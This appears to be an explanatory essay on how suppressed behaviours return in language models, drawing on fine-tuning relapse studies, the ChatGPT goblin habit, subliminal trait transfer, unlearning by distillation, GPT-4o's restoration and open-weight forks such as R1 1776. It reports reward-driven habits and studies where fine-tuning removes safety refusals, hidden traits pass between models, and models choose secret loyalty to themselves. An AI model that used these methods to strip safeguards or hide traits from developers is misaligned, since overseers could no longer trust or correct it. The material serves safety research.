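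In the experiment by He and colleagues, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% under unrelated training, which doubled the odds. Gupta and colleagues measured drift by a factor of 1.5 on Gemma and 1.9 on Llama, and drift of that size would account for most of the increase. They used different models and data, so their result is only a reason to doubt that the increase was a relapse.

Shared drift has a plausible mechanism. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and Gupta and colleagues tracked a small set of them that transmit a hint's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they have without a hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that hints still caused after suppression, while resetting random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. Suppression had weakened a mechanism that both the treated and the untreated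 models still used, and further training may strengthen it in both.

A tester can also mistake incomplete suppression for a relapse. In this experiment, every training hint came before the question. The four methods removed between 72% and 97% of hint-following when the test hint was also in that position, but two of them removed less than 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. If users of a suppressed model started putting their hints last, the behaviour would seem to return although nobody had changed the weights.

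### Safe behaviour can come back too

Later training can also suppress good behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied versions of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They fine-tuned these on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. After 100 examples, the models complied with most of the harmful requests, while their general knowledge declined much less.

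The refusals then returned even more readily than they had disappeared. Ten safety examples were enough to restore them fully after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Some refusals came back without any training. When Guo and colleagues started each reply with an apology, one model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. A few opening words can't have taught the model which requests are harmful, so it must still have been able to distinguish them. This fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the start of a reply.

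Guo and colleagues found that a tendency to refuse harmful requests still built up in the model's middle layers, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it near the output. Replacing the state of the last layer with that of the safe model restored 97% of the original preference for refusing.

In the terms of the replicator equation, neither refusing nor complying had gone extinct, so each could recover once training favoured it again.

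A behaviour can return even while the change that suppressed it stays in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models directly, which reduced their average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on general data, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, brought the rate back up to 61%. This training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, because the models had learned another way to refuse. A developer who suppressed flattery with a similar edit could inspect the weights and find the edit intact, even though the chatbot had started flattering users again.

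Refusals rose to only 7% with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two results because the data and settings differed. The gap in refusals is still what we would expect from the sampling threshold, because only the supervised data included complete refusals.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for why fine-tuned behaviour is fragile. They call a model elastic if, after it is trained on one dataset, a simple procedure with far less data brings it back close to where it started. They argue that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more text than any later stage.

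Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing them all with one shared code. Adding a small new dataset makes the code slightly worse for the old ones. Under their assumptions, the amount by which compression worsens for each old dataset is inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

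The theorem describes real fine-tuning only loosely. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas developers normally fine-tune on the new data alone.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards an earlier stage of training is easier than moving it forward. This held in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes narrowly (a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721). The second, rebound, is that models with more training in a behaviour lose it faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In the models given the most initial examples, the behaviour declined fastest at first and then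 levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the account to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from a model's own predictions do most to trigger the reversion.

Because the second stage used opposite data, these experiments can't separate a pull towards pretraining from the push of the new examples. The extension in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has the same difficulty, since an example far from a model's predictions also pushes the model hardest towards that example. Unrelated data make a better test, and the results of He and colleagues with such data are partly consistent with a pull towards the original model. Hint-following rose towards the original 26.1%, while misalignment after supervised suppression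 fell towards the original 1.5%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed to suppress hint-following, leaving it at 74.8%, and the same unrelated data reduced it to 5.2%. But the original rate was 19.8%, so hint-following fell well below the level that a pull towards the original model would have restored. The worked solutions in the unrelated data probably had an effect of their own, perhaps by encouraging careful reasoning.

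Elasticity also implies that the most thoroughly suppressed behaviour should return fastest. In the misalignment test, however, PEARL suppressed misalignment most and its model relapsed least. The recovery of refusals also fits the theory poorly, because ten examples moved a model away from its pretrained behaviour, which should be harder than moving it back.

Huang and colleagues found that the pull works both ways. Models that they had trained to give bad advice returned to their baseline within a few steps of training on good advice, much as safe models lost their safety. Their theory explains this without giving pretraining a special role. In its simplest case, each reply is a single choice and training on one reply doesn't affect the others. If S is the share of frank replies, one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it in proportion to

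S(1 − S) [ Σ(a_i − b_i)p_i + (1 − S)Σb_i² − SΣa_i² ]

Here a_i is the share of wording i among the frank replies, b_i its share among the flattering ones, and p_i its share in the new training data. The factor S(1 − S) also appears in the replicator equation for two variants, and the bracket takes the place of the payoff difference. The first term in the bracket is the effect of the new data. The other two terms are the rebound, which works against whichever kind of reply is common.

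The rebound is stronger when the common replies are alike. If every frank reply uses the same stock sentence, Σa_i² is 1. If ten wordings are equally common, it is 0.1, and the pull away from frankness is only a tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues tested this with safety training that ranged from one fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles. Among equally safe models, those with more uniform training lost their safety faster, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in a full-sized model, so the experiments only show that behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

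Earlier training also leaves traces that a pull towards pretraining would not explain. Huang and colleagues trained models in a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored the same as at the start, and then taught it again. The models relearned faster when the first round had lasted longer. In one run, the untouched model assigned a typical probability of 25% to each token in the first-round safety answers. The figure was 35% for a model whose safety score had returned to the same baseline after a long first round.

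This seems to conflict with the finding that suppressed models were slower than the original to become misaligned again. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues stopped once behaviour was back at its baseline, while He and colleagues went further, training on good answers to a wide range of questions and, with PEARL, on recovery from bad ones. To predict how the next update will affect flattery, the poetry company would therefore have to give the same further training to a copy of the corrected chatbot and a copy of one that never had the problem, then compare how much flattery each produces.

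## Do behaviours pass to new models through training data?

A new model can pick up an old model's habits without inheriting any of its weights, because companies often train new models on text that earlier ones wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how ChatGPT came to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and why the habit grew again in a model that never had the chat style where it began.

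### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, a set of style instructions. One of them, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, and OpenAI trained the model for this style with a separate reward signal. The company later compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had not intended the signal to favour these words, but outputs containing them tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

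The first signs came in November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI now saw that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other settings.

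The remaining third of the mentions appeared in replies to users who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other replies, which come from the same weights. By the log-ratio rule, the selection pressure was about equal in both settings.

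The habit then entered the training data. Developers reuse some of the outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and some of the highly rewarded outputs contained goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs had a legitimate reason to be there.)

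OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. Based on the figures above, they should have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then got the same replies as everyone else. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but this came too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows creatures that are clearly relevant. The instruction doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without it.

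The case is good evidence that a habit can pass from one model to the next through data, but OpenAI has not described a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples. The faulty reward may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, in which case some of the new goblin mentions came from new selection rather than inheritance. The habit had also never gone extinct, so its return in GPT-5.5 was a suppressed variant becoming more common. A third of the mentions had occurred in replies without the Nerdy personality, and retiring that personality did not remove what the model had learned from the Nerdy training.

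Outside checks gave mixed results. Arena, a site that compares models, plotted creature words in the answers of successive GPT models and confirmed the trend. It had given the models no instruction against goblins. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* could hardly get GPT-5.5 to mention them. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, whereas GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in any of ten replies when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. A direct question about creatures would probably miss the habit, which OpenAI's staff had noticed in metaphors during coding work.

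It isn't clear how well the filter worked, because OpenAI does not seem to have published a goblin rate for any model after GPT-5.5. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes only a joke by the company's chief executive that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A word filter can catch the goblin habit because the habit consists of using certain words. It would not catch a trait that passes from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

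In their main experiments, the researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. The researchers train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and then ask for its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under the most effective of the initial settings.

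Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, according to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d in them. On any training text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJ·d. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

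d · (JᵀJ d) = |J d|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if J·d is zero. This is true for lists of numbers as much as for stories about wolves. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. It doesn't determine how far the student moves, and if the two models start from different weights, the overlap can be positive or negative.

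*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a less formal version of this idea. A trait shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and that shift maps back to the trait only in a student with the same internal structure. On this view, teacher and student must share their initial weights for the trait to pass between them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models. Some versions differ in their initial weights, others in the order of their training data. Each student of a teacher biased towards an animal had a control trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control,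 and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

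When the two models shared neither initial weights nor data order, the preference rarely passed from one to the other, and the effect was usually weak, though the largest increase was 61 points. Even so, the researchers counted 5,010 students that picked up the preference, while chance alone would seldom have given more than 586. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary distillation might transfer less.

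Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, determined by the "rank". The wolf preference peaked at rank 32, and at rank 512 the student mentioned wolves in only 10.3% of its answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model even when all the weights were trained, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, even if it has a large influence in bigger models.

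The trace in the data can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues took an unbiased model's answers and replaced each number with one drawn at random, based only on how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so how the trace is stored seems to vary between models. In either case, the lists contain no visible reference to wolves.

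Ordinary prose can transmit traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student, and the student trained on the teacher's faithful paraphrases. Two of five traits passed on strongly, two weakly and one not detectably. The teacher doesn't have to write the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a biased teacher only scores existing examples, and the student trains on those it scores highest. If the poetry company used last year's flattering chatbot to tidy up or select examples for this year's, it could reintroduce some flattery, even if a human editor approved every example.

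The company might then not notice what it had reintroduced. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's trait, and testing only for the teacher's trait can miss this.

### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every next token. Tang and colleagues, who note that developers increasingly use this method, tested it with teachers that preferred bears, after filtering bears and associated words out of the text. The student still picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a separate comparison of small models, sharing the teacher's base model did not consistently help the preference pass to the student.

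Much of this transfer is easier to explain than the transfer through numbers. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position, and the student learned to match that probability. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the transfer dropped sharply, though some remained in the case where teacher and student were the same model.

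On-policy training protects less against the return of a suppressed behaviour when the student learns from a teacher's probabilities. The protection depends on the sampling threshold, but the teacher's probabilities also cover words that the student did not write. If the poetry company used its old chatbot as the teacher, the new one could learn to prefer "stunning" to "uneven" without having written a flattering comment.

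### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues studied how long such a trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and built a chain of ten students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

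From the first student to the tenth, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average. Training neither rewarded nor penalised owls, so this is roughly how fast the trait faded through imperfect inheritance alone. Roe and colleagues had earlier run similar chains on ordinary text that openly showed the trait, and those traits also mostly faded or held steady. A trait could last longer or grow if it were also rewarded, as the Nerdy signal rewarded goblins.

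Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers because most of those teachers' output passed the number filter, so the rates are not typical. Another teacher, trained the same way, kept answering in words, so the filter removed nearly all its output. Its trait died out along the chain.

A tester could easily mistake the trait in the tenth students for an extinct one. All training had used Qwen's standard system prompt, a short text describing the model's identity. Without this prompt, the students did not mention an owl in any of 180 answers. Nief and colleagues had found a similar dependence, with their student's preference for wolves falling from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the prompt.

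But the trait was still in the weights. Vo and colleagues measured the difference in internal activity between the tenth student in each chain and the original model, then added that difference to the original model's activity as it wrote. At the highest strength they report, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, still without the prompt. When they did the same with a student from a chain that had never had the trait, the original model never mentioned owls.

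### Distilling a suppressed model

Distillation can also fail to transfer a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on only the English text.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained two students to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical to its own. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialised student took about as long as the English-only model. Since both had imitated the same teacher, the difference must have come from their starting weights. Once a student's outputs match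 the teacher's, imitation training has no errors left to correct, so it doesn't remove whatever else the weights contain.

A developer who wants to remove something from a finished model usually has no clean model to imitate. So Lee and colleagues suppressed the Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods and trained a fresh student on the outputs of each suppressed model. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

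They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, suppressing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The weakest result came from a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for a better-suppressed teacher. How well the teacher is suppressed therefore matters, probably because the student also learns from what the teacher still gets right.

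This is compatible with subliminal learning, in which students pick up traits that nobody can see in the data, because distillation copies whatever affects the teacher's outputs. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same starting weights can acquire the preference from those numbers. Well-suppressed Korean hardly affects the outputs, so the student has almost nothing to copy, which corresponds to a J·d close to zero in the calculation above. A student that starts from random weights also has no Korean of its own for later training to strengthen. The amount of information probably matters too, since a language takes far more information to transmit than a preference for one animal.

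If the poetry company's old chatbot still flatters in 2% of its replies, a new chatbot trained on those replies that imitates them perfectly will do the same. If the new chatbot also starts from the old one's weights, it keeps any tendency to flatter that the frankness training left in them. Training it from scratch would avoid inheriting that tendency through the weights, but it would still learn flattery from the replies. Even this is partly a guess, because Lee and colleagues tested capabilities, not dispositions such as flattery.

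Training from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues tried a compromise. They shrank the weights of a suppressed model, added random noise, and then repaired the damaged copy by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. With more noise, the copy needed more repair training but relearned the suppressed behaviour more slowly. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, and making it took 60 to 80% as much computing power.

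### Descriptions of old behaviours in pretraining text

The examples so far involve text that a model wrote or scored. Pretraining data also contain text about AI systems, including news reports and research papers on how earlier ones misbehaved. A base model learns from these how an "AI assistant" is likely to act, which might be enough to bring an old behaviour back.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Two of them got millions of additional synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then answered questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant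 could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

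Removing most of the text about AI reduced misaligned choices in both groups, so ordinary writing about AI seems to influence how a model acts. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and only in the situations the documents described. After the usual later training, the model with the added bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a bad behaviour easier to target later. But they also found that adding such documents in some other ways caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

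Aligned examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. In terms of the equations, immigration through pretraining text can bring in behaviours that developers want as well as those they had removed.

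None of these documents described a habit that a developer had trained out of an earlier model, so the experiment supports this route back only indirectly. A model can also know about a habit without having it. A later model can learn from published accounts that ChatGPT used to mention goblins, and this might make it slightly more inclined to mention them when it acts as ChatGPT. The goblin-filled examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data were a far more direct source of the habit. If OpenAI also applies its filter for creature words to pretraining text, the filter will remove most of the articles about the goblins.

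## Do stored copies and forks preserve what developers remove?

A behaviour that passes from model to model through training data usually fades a little, as the preference for owls did, but a saved copy of the weights preserves it exactly. A company that withdraws a model can still keep the weights on a disk, where neither selection nor further training acts on them. The model's share of all models in use falls to zero, but whoever holds the file can raise it again, even if no users are left for others to copy.

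### Restoring a saved version

In April 2025, OpenAI removed a behaviour by going back to a saved version of a model. On Friday, April 25, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

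The previous version therefore went from practically none of GPT-4o's ChatGPT traffic to all of it in about a day. This is impossible under the replicator equation, because a variant that nobody uses cannot grow. The speed of the switch depended on how fast OpenAI could safely change its servers, not on how many people still had the old version.

A rollback restores a whole earlier model, so when OpenAI rolled back the April update to GPT-4o to remove its flattery, it also lost the update's changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. But OpenAI didn't have to worry about the kind of relapse that follows further fine-tuning, because the restored weights were the ones it had used before.

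OpenAI could also bring the flattery back from the same archive. It continued to investigate the update after the rollback, so it presumably kept the flattering version too, and restoring that version would be no harder than the rollback was.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Four months later, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o itself in response to users' demands. It had released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users found the new model cold. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and said the company would "watch usage" when deciding for how long (post quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-4o was available again within a week of the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

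OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. This resembles innovation driven by demand, except that users could only ask OpenAI to bring the model back. If OpenAI had deleted the weights, complaints could not have brought back the same model.

A developer can restore a model without restoring everything it used to do. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their emotional or sensitive messages. The head of ChatGPT called this a safety measure, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save GPT-4o.

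On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o. They had a point, since more people may have wanted to use GPT-4o than the figure counted. OpenAI said that it had built some of what people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including a "Friendly" style and a warmth control. A trait can thus return in a new model while the old model stays in the archive.

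The retirement did not cover the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI plans to shut down the API's last two general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, along with any versions customers have fine-tuned from them. A model that has been shut down is not necessarily extinct, because "shutdown" means that it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards.

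*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who didn't want to depend on OpenAI's decision and used the API to train substitutes on GPT-4o's outputs. This is a form of distillation, so the substitutes may have picked up GPT-4o's manner without matching it closely.

In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, which predates the flattering update, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied by October. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released Anthropic model for at least as long as the company exists.

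### Copies that a fix can't reach

An archived model returns only if its owner restores it. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can restore it.

A correction reaches only the people who install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them outside monitored environments.

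Suppose 1,000 people downloaded the flattering version of the poetry chatbot, and each month a fifth of those who still run it switch to the corrected one. After a year, about 69 still run the old version. The people who like flattery have the least reason to switch, however. If 100 people never switch and the other 900 switch at the same monthly rate, about 162 still run the old version after a year, and the number never falls below 100.

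Old copies probably fall out of use mainly because people lose interest in them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after its release and lasts about six weeks on average. The files remain available after that and work as well as they did at release.

Downloaded copies preserve good behaviour in the same way. If GPT-4o had been an open model, anyone running a copy from March 2025 would have avoided the update that made the model flatter its users.

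### What the family trees record

The largest study of how much a fork keeps of its parent is by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for 1.86 million models and linked parent to child for every recorded fine-tune, merge, adapter (a small add-on to the weights) and quantised copy (one with rounded weights, which takes up less memory). Some of the resulting lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long.

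To measure inheritance, they used only the fine-tunes, so that each model had a single parent. They treated a model's metadata, a short structured record that includes its licence, languages, task and tags, as its DNA. They calculated how similar any two models' metadata were from how often each term appeared, giving rare terms more weight. They did the same for model cards, the longer descriptions that many developers write.

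Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because siblings are separated by two rounds of changes and a parent and child by only one.

A small calculation shows what it takes for siblings to be closer. Suppose each child changes a certain trait with probability m, independently of the others and always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, while two siblings match with probability

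(1 − m)² + m²

because either both kept the old value or both adopted the new one. The siblings are more likely to match only if m is above one half. At m = 0.8, they match 68% of the time, and parent and child only 20%. So for at least some traits in some families, most of the children must be making the same change. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among these models is fast and has a direction.

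Some of the effect may come from how people fill in the records. A fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag naming its parent. Its siblings share that tag, but the parent doesn't have it. Model cards showed the same overall pattern, but software generates many of them from a template.

Several traits drifted in a consistent direction:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child | How consistent |
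|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to looser ones | 15% of children changed it; one ordering of the 20 commonest licences fits 84% of the changes |
| Language | From many languages to a few, mostly English | Strong drift towards English |
| Model card | Shorter, more often automatic | The child's card is about half as long |
| Task | From extracting features to generating text, then to classification and reinforcement learning | 23% of children changed it; one ordering fits 95% of the changes |

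Changes in licence matter to anyone who hopes to control open models by contract. Google's Gemma licence requires people who pass on a modified Gemma to include a copy of the agreement. Among fine-tuned models, however, this licence is most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which requires this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

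None of these traits measures a model's behaviour. Changing a licence tag from Gemma to MIT doesn't change the model's replies, and a model whose record lists only English may still write good Korean. No tag records flattery, so a fork could start or stop flattering users without any change in its metadata. The study therefore can't show how faithfully forks inherit their parents' behaviour. It does suggest that such behaviour would be hard to trace, because a warning in the parent's model card may well be missing from a fork's card that is half as long. The trees also omit unrecorded links.

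By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 113,000 derivatives. People make some forks specifically to undo a developer's training. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models from which people had removed the tendency to refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024.

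### R1 1776: a fork that restores suppressed answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The model avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. In February, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fork it had fine-tuned to answer questions about these subjects. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how human experts identified about 300 censored topics and Perplexity then collected 40,000 prompts related to them. The suppressed behaviour here was answering such questions, and an outside company tried to restore it.

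Perplexity tested the fork on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and other language models as judges. In the fork's model card, *R1 1776*, the company describes the model as unbiased and uncensored, with no loss of reasoning ability.

Independent tests were less favourable. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that the fork handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" when asked in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a developer known as xlr8harder also saw the fork refuse many requests in Chinese. He suspected that the training had not generalised from one language to the other.

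Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found another reason in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They studied a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 that descends from Meta's Llama through a DeepSeek model. They searched each model for topics it would refuse, rather than using a fixed list of questions, and counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the requests about it. The table shows the results for ten groups of politically sensitive topics.

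| Model | Origin | Groups refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta's original | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Llama, fine-tuned by DeepSeek | 10 |
| R1 1776, full precision | DeepSeek's model, fine-tuned by Perplexity | 0 |
| R1 1776, 8-bit | The same fork with rounded weights | 10 |

The refusals appeared, vanished and came back within one line of descent. Rounding the model's weights to save memory brought them back, without any training or new examples. Perplexity had not eliminated the refusals in the strictest sense, because they returned without any information from outside.

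A possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.410 to 0.412, rounding to the nearest hundredth returns the weight to 0.41. In the equations, rounding would be a copying error that tends to lead back to the parent.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had been running the rounded version in its own service, although it had evaluated the unrounded one. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025. The two earlier tests date from March, so rounding may have caused some of the refusals in them. It is hard to see how rounding would explain why the answers improved in English but not in Chinese.

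People can still download the DeepSeek model that R1 1776 was made from, and R1 1776 is only one of 285 fine-tuned versions recorded on Hugging Face. Some open models now refuse the questions and others answer them, and neither company can remove the other's version.

### How common are the forks?

That a behaviour exists somewhere doesn't mean that many people encounter it. Suppose forks of the poetry chatbot account for 5% of its use, one fork in ten flatters every poet, and the flattering forks are as popular as the others. If the official chatbot never flatters, the behaviour's share of all replies is

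0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5%. If there are 1,000 forks and one official chatbot, however, almost 10% of the models flatter. Counting models would therefore exaggerate the problem by a factor of 20.

The result depends on flattering forks being no more popular than the rest. If they attract half of the forks' users, the share is 2.5%. At a million poems a day, even 0.5% is 5,000 flattering replies, probably to much the same people each day, since they chose a fork that flatters them.

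A small share can also grow. If users came to prefer flattery and its payoff exceeded that of frankness by 0.5, its share would rise from 0.5% to one half in about 11 units of time under the log-ratio rule. A developer who considers only how common flattery is today would overlook this possibility. Prevalence still matters, though, because a developer who checks only whether the behaviour exists would treat a fork with three users like one with three million.

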